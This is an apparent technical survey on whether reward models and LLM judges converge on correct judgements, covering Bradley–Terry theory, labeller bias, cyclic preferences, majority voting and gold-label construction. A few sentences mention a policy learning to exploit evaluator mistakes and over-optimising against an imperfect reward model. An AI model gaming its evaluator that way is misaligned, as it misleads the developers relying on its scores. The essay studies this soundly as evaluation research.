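# Whether learned evaluators converge on correct judgements or only on stable scores

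## What it means for an evaluator to converge on correct judgements

An evaluator is an automated system that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers rely on evaluators because people cannot read everything that language models write, and because much of it, such as essays, research reports and long coding sessions, has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. The two main families are reward models and LLM judges. The scores of both tend to stabilize with increases in, for example, the size of the training set or the number of times the evaluator is queried. A stable score can still be wrong, so anyone relying on one needs to know exactly what has stabilized and what it has converged to.

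### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, usually after training on pairs of responses in which a label marks the better one. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. Developers replace a language model's last layer with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, then adjust the weights until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to preferences by treating the chance that people prefer one response to another as a function of the difference between the two scores.

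An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare responses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and set out the formats still in use. The judge either compares two answers, picking the better one or declaring a tie, or scores a single answer. In both formats it may be given a reference solution. In their tests GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

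The families overlap. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with reward models, distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write their assessment as text. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model. The distinction matters for convergence because a discriminative reward model with fixed weights gives the same text essentially the same score every time, while a judge that samples its wording may change its verdict from one call to the next.

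Developers use evaluators mainly to train models, select outputs and run benchmarks. In training, the model whose outputs the evaluator scores is called the policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback works. Developers fine-tune the policy on demonstrations, train a reward model on human preferences, and then train the policy to raise its reward without moving too far from where it started. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In benchmarks, the evaluator may compare two chatbots or check a response against a list of criteria. An evaluator's mistake misranks a model on a leaderboard, while in training the policy can learn to exploit the mistake.

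### Four things that can grow

People say that an evaluator's scores "have converged" when any of four quantities has grown large, and the phrase means something different each time.

When a team trains a reward model on ten thousand pairs of responses, then a hundred thousand, then a million, its scores on a fixed set of responses at some point stop changing. The model has then learned roughly all it can from labels of that kind, and whether it has learned the right thing depends on the labels. The effect of more data also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question site StackExchange, using users' votes to decide which answer counted as better. Test loss, a measure of how badly the scores predict the labels, kept falling on test sets with planted flaws. On sets with checkable answers it fell mainly for the larger models, and on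 sets of subjective preferences it showed no trend. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a pool of almost all the popular open preference datasets did no better than the project's own curated mixture, so adding more pairs does not guarantee improvement.

Model size can be varied separately, and Wang and colleagues used models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. If scores stop changing as the model gets bigger on the same data, capacity is probably no longer the bottleneck. This is not evidence about whether the labels are correct, since a bigger model can fit a mistaken label at least as well as a small one.

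Engineers usually say that a model has converged over training steps when its loss has flattened and further updates barely change its weights. The model has then found a good fit to the data it was given. This is easy to confuse with convergence as the amount of data grows, because one curve can show both. Wang and colleagues, for instance, never reused an example, so their curve over steps was also a curve over data. The training loss of their largest model declined smoothly for a long time, then dropped abruptly at about 12.6 million examples, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a model has converged.

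When a judge evaluates the same item repeatedly, its weights and prompt don't change, so it learns nothing. The average or majority verdict settles on whatever the judge says most often. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority, and it took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, so the 95% figure is compatible with any rate of correct judgements.

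### Stability, correctness and two sorts of error

Stability is how little an evaluator's scores or verdicts change when someone repeats the judging, rewords the prompt or retrains the evaluator. Correctness is how often its verdicts match the truth. Measuring correctness requires gold labels, which a test treats as correct.

Gold labels can come from a checkable answer, such as the solution to a sum, or from expert adjudication. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of annotators label 2,458 items independently and then rechecked every disagreement. Researchers can also construct items so that the labels are known from the start. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short science answers from chosen statements and so knew which statements each one contained.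 Some experiments use a substitute for gold labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "gold" rewards for much smaller ones. This is convenient for studying how a small model approaches a large one, but it leaves open whether the large one is right.

A judge can give stable scores without judging correctly, for example by passing every answer. When Zheng and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of cases in which it gave the same result after the two answers swapped places rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They declined to call this an improvement in accuracy, warning that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Some of the stability in judges' scores looks like insensitivity to changes that should matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen,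 Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges averaged 0.945 for holding steady under superficial edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the thing being judged.

Suppose a judge's score for an item is the true value, plus a fixed offset *b*, plus noise with variance *s*² that is independent on each call. The average of *k* calls then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*k*. As *k* grows, the random error from the noise shrinks toward zero, but the systematic error from the offset stays the same.

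Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured both parts on 977 Brazilian school essays, each of which 12 judges scored three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Noise between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the variance in scores. Differences in severity between judges made up 16.7%, and the judges' particular disagreements about particular essays another 14.3%. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 below it. Averaging more calls from the harsh judge would give a beautifully reproducible score about 189 points too low, or as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". (The reference scores came from essay-correction websites, so the zero point is itself uncertain. The 219-point spread between judges does not depend on it.)

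Systematic error can vary from item to item instead of shifting every score by the same amount. Zhu's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, credited answers with 10.4% of the statements they lacked and missed only 0.1% of those they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Noise is very unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern.

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on what varies between tries. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Such an error is systematic when the prompt is fixed, so repeated calls won't reveal it, but it becomes random and partly averages out when many prompts are used. Differences in severity likewise partly average out across a panel of judges. Averaging over prompts or judges does not remove an error that all of them share.

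Ideally, an evaluator would be *consistent* in the statistical sense, meaning that the chance of its estimate missing the true value by more than any given margin shrinks towards zero as data grow. (The literature on LLM judges uses "consistency" to mean stability instead.) If someone measures a thousand people with a tape that reads two centimetres short, the average settles on a height two centimetres too low. It is a consistent estimator of the tape's readings but not of people's heights. Likewise, a judge's majority vote is a consistent estimator of the verdict the judge favours, which may or may not be correct.

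### A worked example of repeated voting

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts might be right with probability 0.7 on each independent try for 80% of items, and with probability 0.3 for the other 20%. A single try would then be right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Two tries on the same item agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% for either kind of item.

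The judge now votes an odd number of times, and the majority decides its verdict. The last column gives the chance that two separate rounds of voting return the same verdict.

| Votes per round | Right on the 80% | Right on the 20% | Right overall | Two rounds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 67.0% | 66.1% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
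| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 79.0% | 96.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With more votes, the judge's self-agreement approaches 100% and its accuracy approaches 80%. Voting helps overall because it removes the 24 points of error that came from chance mistakes on items the judge usually gets right. But it adds 6 points of error on items the judge usually gets wrong, because its occasional correct verdicts are now outvoted.

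Swapping the two shares, so that the judge leans the wrong way on 80% of items, leaves the agreement column exactly the same. But accuracy now starts at 38% and falls towards 20% as votes are added. Someone who saw only the two judges' repeated verdicts could not tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues found a real case much like this one. They asked an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether coding agents had met particular requirements, nine times per requirement. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of the requirements. On the remaining 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a three-vote majority 6.5%, a seven-vote majority 2.4% and a nine-vote majority never. The final zero is true by construction, since the same nine runs decided which requirements went into that group, but the decline before it is what the arithmetic of majority voting predicts. The model's overall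 score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it was 3.6 points below the single-vote score. The other five models in the test gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes, so voting is often worth the extra runs, but it can improve accuracy only up to a limit, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

### The claim to test

We can test whether an evaluator converges on correct judgements by checking whether its held-out error falls towards zero, or towards the limit set by label quality, as data, model size, training or votes increase. We should measure this error on the kinds of outputs people will use the evaluator to judge.

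*Held-out error* means error against gold labels that nobody used to train the evaluator or to choose its prompt and settings. Training loss can keep falling while performance on new items stays flat, as happened on Wang and colleagues' subjective tests. In Peng and colleagues' coding tests, stricter instructions changed judges' scores by between −9.2 and +11.8 points. If someone tries several wordings and keeps the one that scores best on the test labels, those labels are no longer held out, and some of the apparent gain will be luck.

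An evaluator converges on correct judgements if its error rate falls towards zero as it gets more training. An evaluator with 90% accuracy may be good enough for some jobs, but if its accuracy stays at 90% however much more training it gets, it has converged on something other than the correct judgements.

Gold labels contain mistakes. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a flawless evaluator will show a measured error of 5%, and one that keeps scoring below that has probably started to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. A test of convergence has to allow for this, or even a flawless evaluator would fail. The label error rate also has to be estimated, because otherwise anyone could blame a disappointing plateau on noisy labels. The two groups of annotators in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of items, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.808. The 9.6%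 disagreement is not the error rate of the final labels, because adjudication presumably corrected many of the mistakes. Disagreement also misses mistakes that both groups made, so it mostly reveals random errors rather than systematic ones.

People probably overlook the last clause, about *the outputs for which people will use the evaluator*, most often. A judge's accuracy depends on the kind of material it is judging. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, scored 89.3 out of 100 when Peng and colleagues had it check research reports and 70.8 when it checked coding sessions. GPT-5.4 ranked fifth on the reports and first on the coding sessions. A drop in a judge's error on one kind of output is therefore weak evidence about its error on the other.

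Training makes this harder because the policy's outputs change as it learns to raise its score, so the evaluator must have low error on some outputs that do not yet exist when it is tested. The policy will produce responses unlike those in the reward model's finite training set, and Raheja and Pochhi list the need to generalise to them among the method's basic approximations. Aouad and colleagues note that, past some point, optimising harder against an imperfect reward model can leave true performance flat or make it worse.

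## What more preference data can and cannot teach a reward model

With more preference data, a reward model usually gets closer to its labellers' preferences, which may or may not favour correct answers. Reward models built on the Bradley–Terry model are simple enough that researchers can work out the scores that training approaches, and so see where a limit error would come from. A limit error is an error rate that remains however much more data of the same kind developers add.

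### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

If *r* is a response's score, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A wins, *p*, is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, *p* is 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

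The training loss for each labelled pair is −ln σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)). It is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher.

These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions or the loss. If labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, you can also add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing either. The comparisons are then no evidence that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than one scoring 3 on another.

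The gap between the scores a reward model learns to give two responses, A and B, depends on how often labellers disagree about which is better. If every labeller prefers A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, however wide the gap gets. The gap therefore measures how reliably labellers prefer A, which may differ from how much better A is.

### When reward differences converge to the true ones

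*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a chatbot leaderboard with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which gives the Bradley–Terry model plenty of data to estimate each chatbot's score. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its score separately, so the reward model has to predict the score from features of the text.

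Sun and colleagues proved that this can work. As comparisons accumulate, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts preference probabilities with an error that tends to zero, and over most of the feature space its reward differences converge to the true ones. The proof assumes that:

- each response has a fixed true utility;
- each labeller compares the two utilities after adding personal errors, and the difference between these errors follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for each comparison;
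- a known embedding (a list of numbers representing the prompt and response) contains everything needed to compute the true reward;
- the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding;
- few comparisons have preference probabilities very close to 0 or 1;
- the network is sparse, has bounded weights, and grows suitably with the data;
- training comes close to the lowest achievable loss.

The assumption that labellers' errors follow a standard logistic distribution matters most for correctness, because it rules out mistakes that most labellers share. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the errors are random rather than systematic, although Sun and colleagues call them "bias".

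The result is also little help in estimating how much data is enough. The main factor in the error bound shrinks like *n*^(−*k*/(*k* + *d*)), where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the length of the embedding, and *k* depends on how smooth the reward is and how rare extreme probabilities are. With *k* = 4 and *d* = 1,000, halving this factor would take 2^251 times as many comparisons. Reward models plainly learn faster than that, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than a thousand features, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how far a given model's error has fallen.

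### What training finds when no Bradley–Terry model fits

Labellers may not have true utilities. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore start from the comparisons and ask what a reward model can recover from them.

For each pair of responses that labellers compare, the data contain the share of comparisons that each response wins. If response A beats response B in 70 of 100 comparisons, A's estimated share is 0.7. Pukdee and colleagues call the full collection of true shares the conditional preference distribution. More data of the same kind can only make the estimates of these shares more precise, without showing why labellers chose as they did.

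A Bradley–Terry model can represent this distribution only if each response can be given a single reward *r* such that, for every compared pair, the odds that A beats B equal e^*r*(A) divided by e^*r*(B). For example, if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1.

Pukdee and colleagues show that this holds whenever the winner and loser for each prompt are drawn independently. A response's matching score is then ln(*p*₊/*p*₋), where *p*₊ is the probability of drawing it as a winner and *p*₋ as a loser. Developers can arrange this by having one system write the good responses and another the bad ones, but the score then measures how much more likely the first system is than the second to write a given response. If a strong model writes the winners and a weak one the losers, the reward model converges on telling the two apart, so it rewards the strong model's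 stylistic habits along with its accuracy. Making each winner by editing the loser breaks the independence, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning that a Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

They also prove what happens when it doesn't fit. Take a pair in which A wins a share *ω* of comparisons while the reward model predicts a share *q*. Adding up the loss from the comparisons that A won and those that B won gives an average of

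−*ω* ln *q* − (1 − *ω*) ln(1 − *q*).

This expression, the cross-entropy, is the sum of the entropy of *ω* and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *ω* ln(*ω*/*q*) + (1 − *ω*) ln((1 − *ω*)/(1 − *q*)). The entropy depends only on the labellers, so training can change only the divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *ω*. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it. Perfect training finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence, which matches all the shares if any Bradley–Terry model does.

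Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could match. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores, measured against the closest Bradley–Terry model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On preferences that a Bradley–Terry model could match, it reached 2.8 points. The scores alone would have shown convergence in both cases.

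### Margin and connectivity

How quickly a reward model learns the right order depends partly on the margin, which is the true gap between two scores. The model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap. If labellers compare one pair repeatedly, it takes about 20 comparisons to distinguish a gap of 1 from zero at the usual 95% level, and about 1,540 for a gap of 0.1.

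A reward model with low loss can still misrank two responses when the margin between them is very small. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider classes of models in which some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, always get almost equal scores. On such a pair, a model that gives every response the same score has nearly the lowest possible loss without having learned which response is better. Mohri and Zhong conclude that, for neural networks, a loss close to the minimum does not guarantee a low ranking error on every possible dataset. This is compatible with the result of Sun and colleagues, which concerns the size of gaps. An estimate of −0.001 for a true gap of 0.001 is off by only 0.002, even though it reverses the ranking.

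Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require the preferred response to outscore the other by a minimum margin, which is larger when the two differ more in meaning. This assumes that semantic distance is a good guide to which pairs matter, but a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign might be very close by that measure.

The other influence on learning is connectivity, which describes how well the comparisons link the responses on which developers will test the model. If two scoring functions agree on the gap in every pair that labellers compared but disagree about the test responses, the comparisons can't distinguish them and connectivity is zero. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the smallest possible ratio of two functions' disagreement on the compared pairs to their disagreement on the test responses. Their error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity.

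They also tested the idea on real data, training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. Two safety-focused datasets had connectivities of 3.30 and 0.85 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third, SHP, had a connectivity of 15.14 and an accuracy of 78.4%, even though its margins were the smallest. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had a connectivity of 8.96, the largest margins and an accuracy of 82.2%. Four datasets are weak evidence, and the one with the lowest connectivity gave slightly higher accuracy than the one with the next lowest.

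### Labellers who share a mistake

Suppose labellers compare a right answer with a wrong one and prefer the wrong one 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Let *g* be the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's. The average loss is −0.6 ln σ(*g*) − 0.4 ln σ(−*g*). Its slope is σ(*g*) − 0.6, which is zero at *g* = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, where the loss is lowest.

With *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of the learned gap is roughly 1/√(*n* × 0.6 × 0.4).

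| Comparisons | Standard error | Approximate 95% range of the gap | Chance that the right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.86 to 1.67 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.28 to 0.53 | Less than one in a billion |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.37 to 0.45 | Effectively zero |

If annotators tend to prefer the wrong answer, more of their comparisons make the reward model more likely to rank the answers incorrectly and more confident in that ranking. With only ten comparisons, it might rank them correctly by chance.

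Careless labelling has a much milder effect. If labellers would prefer the right answer 80% of the time, but click the wrong button in a random fifth of comparisons, they choose the right answer in 68% of them. The learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the right answer still scores higher, and more data helps.

A reward model can fit preference data well even when the labellers share a bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses labellers who fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. When a default amounts to a fixed bonus for each response, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the resulting preferences perfectly. If the right answer should score 0.5 higher but the wrong one has a familiarity bonus of 0.905, the model learns to score the wrong answer 0.405 higher. The paper also shows that, without further restrictions, different combinations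 of reward, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well. A better reward model therefore could not separate the bonus from the merit using these comparisons alone. Developers need outside information, such as gold labels or an experiment that varies the format while holding the content fixed.

### Cyclic preferences

Labellers as a group might prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, and more data does not change this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the problem persists even when the reward model's embedding of the text is perfectly informative.

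The exact test for a Bradley–Terry model is whether the log odds around the loop sum to zero. Here they sum to 3 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 2.54, so no such model fits. The sum can differ from zero even when the preferences have a clear order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) therefore distinguishes cyclic components from intransitive preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 70% probability. The closest Bradley–Terry model gives about 64%, 64% and 76%. The probabilities are off but the ranking is right, which may be all that best-of-N selection needs.

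One remedy is to give up on a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and computes a preference for each pair directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains how this allows cycles: the formula changes sign when the two responses swap places, but it does not force the preferences into an order. There is a price in ease of fitting. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no parametric model capable of intransitive preferences can have a concave log-likelihood, so training may stop at a fit that is not the best one. (Neural reward models generally lack that guarantee anyway.)

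Without a single score, there may be no best response to train the policy toward. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against any other policy's. In the example, that policy would produce A, B and C each a third of the time.

These remedies assume that the cycle is worth preserving. That is reasonable if labellers are weighing several qualities, such as tone, brevity and detail. But if they are judging which answer is closest to the truth, a cycle means that at least one of the three majorities must be mistaken, and a model that reproduces the cycle has learned that mistake too.

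### Mixed populations of labellers

Most preference datasets pool labels from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. They proved that, with unlimited data and uniformly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of winning against the other responses. This is harmless when a Bradley–Terry model accurately describes the pooled preferences, because the Borda order then matches the reward order, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also shows.

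When users' preferences differ, a reward model's ranking can fail to reflect average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average effect of including it is a gain of 1.2 points, but the reward model is trained only on comparisons, 80% of which favour leaving it out. The model's ranking follows Borda count, a measure of how often each response beats the alternatives, so changing the other responses in the dataset can also reverse the order of two that nobody has altered.

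For correctness, the important mixture is probably one of experts and non-experts. Suppose a third of labellers are experts who choose the right answer 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses the wrong one 80% of the time. The wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons, as it did in the earlier example where every labeller was slightly misled, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.405. It would also learn this gap if 20% of labellers always chose the wrong answer and the rest chose at random.

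Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference for each pair, so no amount of such data can distinguish these three cases. They propose asking some labellers the same question twice and letting some abstain. If every labeller chooses the wrong answer 60% of the time, two answers to the same question differ 48% of the time, whether they come from one person or two. With the mixture of experts and others, two answers from one person differ only 32% of the time. Letting labellers abstain would identify those with no preference.

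The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent, which is false if the person remembers the first one. It also assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either response when forced to pick. Saravanan and colleagues tested the calculation only on synthetic data. In a related result, Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more responses.

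Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response. On data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, it detected the conflict between them. Scoring responses cautiously, with a penalty for a wide range, also greatly reduced how often the model preferred harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards). The method needs assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and someone still has to decide how cautious to be. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people would allocate humanitarian aid, instead learns several sets of preferences and chooses among them using known characteristics of the context. This works only for characteristics that the dataset records. None of these methods can identify which group is right, because a cluster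 of experts is hard to distinguish from a cluster of cranks when neither is labelled.

### A wrong model of how people choose

Using the Bradley–Terry formula also requires an assumption about what people are comparing. This matters most for tasks with many steps, where labellers compare two short segments of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the segment with more total reward (its partial return). In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people respond instead to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. Suppose one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall, and the other shows a car getting scraped as it escapes a crash. The first segment has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but most people would presumably prefer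 the second.

Knox and colleagues give three cases in which even unlimited preferences based on partial return fail to determine the best behaviour. In one, labellers never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays nothing. Labellers always prefer winning to safety and safety to losing. Their preferences would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then lose on average. Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency would give information about the size of the prize.

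Another case involves tasks that vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward for each step leaves preferences between equally long segments unchanged, but it can reverse the agent's goal. An agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to finish, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids finishing. In the remaining case, segments are a single step long, as they usually are for language models, so the preferences contain no information about how heavily to discount later rewards.

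Knox and colleagues prove that if labellers choose by regret and label every possible pair of segments infinitely often, their preferences determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. In tests with people labelling segments of a simple delivery game, the regret model predicted preferences better and led to better policies. But it assumes that people can recognise the best decisions when they see them, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. The first assumption seems weakest where developers most want help from an evaluator, such as on long technical work that the labellers could not have done themselves.

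### Responses that nobody compared

The recovery guarantee of Pukdee and colleagues covers only the pairs that appear in the data. For other pairs, the reward model extrapolates. In the cyclic example, suppose labellers never compare A with C. A Bradley–Terry model fits the remaining comparisons perfectly and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Labellers would actually choose C 70% of the time, but this error does not show up in the training loss.

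The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons that link the separate parts of the dataset. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which the Bradley–Terry model allows. They expect these comparisons to be easier because response quality varies more across prompts than within one. In their illustration, labellers get about 67% of pairs right at one level of variation and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. Their argument assumes that people judge a poem against a piece of code as reliably as they judge two poems, which seems doubtful.

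When a policy trains against the reward model, the data also needs to cover what the policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish global coverage, where the data adequately represents the outputs of every possible policy, from partial coverage, where it represents only those of the best policy. They report that methods that learn directly from a fixed dataset need global coverage, while reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it generates fresh responses. However, those responses can correct a mistaken reward model only if someone labels them.

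### When the labellers' preferences lead to the truth

A reward model can rank responses wrongly even when labellers choose the better response more than half the time on every pair. Suppose the true order is A, then B, then C, and labellers prefer A to B 51% of the time, B to C 99% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 55.5% of its comparisons and B wins 74%, so by the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues the reward model ranks B above A. This could happen if C contains an obvious mistake that is harder to notice beside A's unfamiliar style.

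Suppose a better response beats a worse one more than half the time and does at least as well as the worse one against every third response. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the better response then has the higher average win rate, or Borda count, and a Bradley–Terry reward model will rank the two correctly given unlimited data. Preferences meet this condition if, for example, labellers' accuracy depends only on the true difference in quality and rises with it. If labellers compare some pairs more often than others, the ranking may be wrong even when the condition holds, because the closest fit depends on how often each pair appears. The ranking will still be correct if a Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly and its scores put the responses in the true order. If the size of the gaps between scores matters too, the scores must also equal the true utilities, up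 to an additive constant.

The comparisons also have to connect all the kinds of responses that people will use the evaluator to score, and the reward model has to be flexible and well trained enough to reach the limit. Developers can investigate much of this with the preference data itself, by looking for loops whose log odds don't sum to zero, measuring connectivity, and asking labellers the same question twice. But the preference data cannot show whether labellers favour the better response, which developers can only learn from gold labels. If every labeller reversed every choice, the fit, the loss and the connectivity would stay the same, and the reward model would converge just as smoothly on the opposite ranking.

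## Building held-out expert labels and measuring agreement with them

An evaluator's agreement with a set of labels is only as good a sign of correctness as the labels are accurate. Every source of gold labels is unreliable on some kinds of cases. Even with good labels, the agreement rate can mislead if the test set is small, lopsided or too similar to the training data.

### Where gold labels come from

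Checkable answers are the easiest labels to trust, and an evaluator that agrees with them can recognise correct answers to tasks of that kind. But what a program can check may differ from what people care about. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to find formulas for 118 scientific problems. A program can measure how well a formula predicts held-out data. It takes more judgement to decide whether the formula makes scientific sense (whether it behaves properly at the limits, for example), and for this they used an LLM judge with a list of criteria for each problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. If fit and validity were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. On one nuclear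 physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

Experts can judge qualities that no program can check. Agreement with them shows that an evaluator reaches the same conclusions as careful, trained people, including any mistakes the experts share. Expert labels are slow to collect, however. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers to 50 questions. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from six models of varying ability, and 10.4 minutes when one capable model had written them all. At the slower rate, three labels for each of 400 pairs would take 208 hours of expert time.

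Crowd preferences are cheaper to collect than expert labels, but agreement with them mainly shows that an evaluator can predict what people like. Feng and colleagues cite figures showing that human raters agree with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on AlpacaFarm, two widely used sets of comparisons. The higher figure that Zheng and colleagues give for MT-Bench raters leaves out ties. If every pair had one right answer and raters erred independently, 66% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 78% of the time, so a flawless judge would match a single rater only that often. When Feng and colleagues ran their consistency test on people, swapping the order of the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs in the harder tasks.

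Labels from a larger reward model, like those Aouad and colleagues used, cost almost nothing, so a test set can be enormous. But agreement with these labels shows only how closely the evaluator matches the larger model. If both learned from similar preference data, they probably share some errors, and measuring their agreement can't detect those.

Finally, researchers can write responses that contain known errors and use those errors as labels. An evaluator that agrees with these labels notices the kinds of errors the researchers thought to include. This is weaker evidence that it notices the errors models make by themselves, which may be harder to spot. The inserted errors can also be flawed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software tool for testing LLM judges, used language models to insert rule violations into 16 transcripts of AI agents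 at work. Human reviewers had to alter 14 of the 16 before using them.

For most open-ended tasks, expert verdicts probably have to be the core of the test set. Constructed errors are a useful addition because their labels don't depend on experts noticing the error.

### Blinding and adjudication

Labellers who can see an evaluator's verdict may be influenced by it, which would make their labels less accurate and inflate the evaluator's agreement with them. Labellers who know that a famous model wrote a response may also rate it too generously. The five experts who checked Huang and colleagues' judges therefore saw neither the judge's label nor the model's name, and they received the items in shuffled order.

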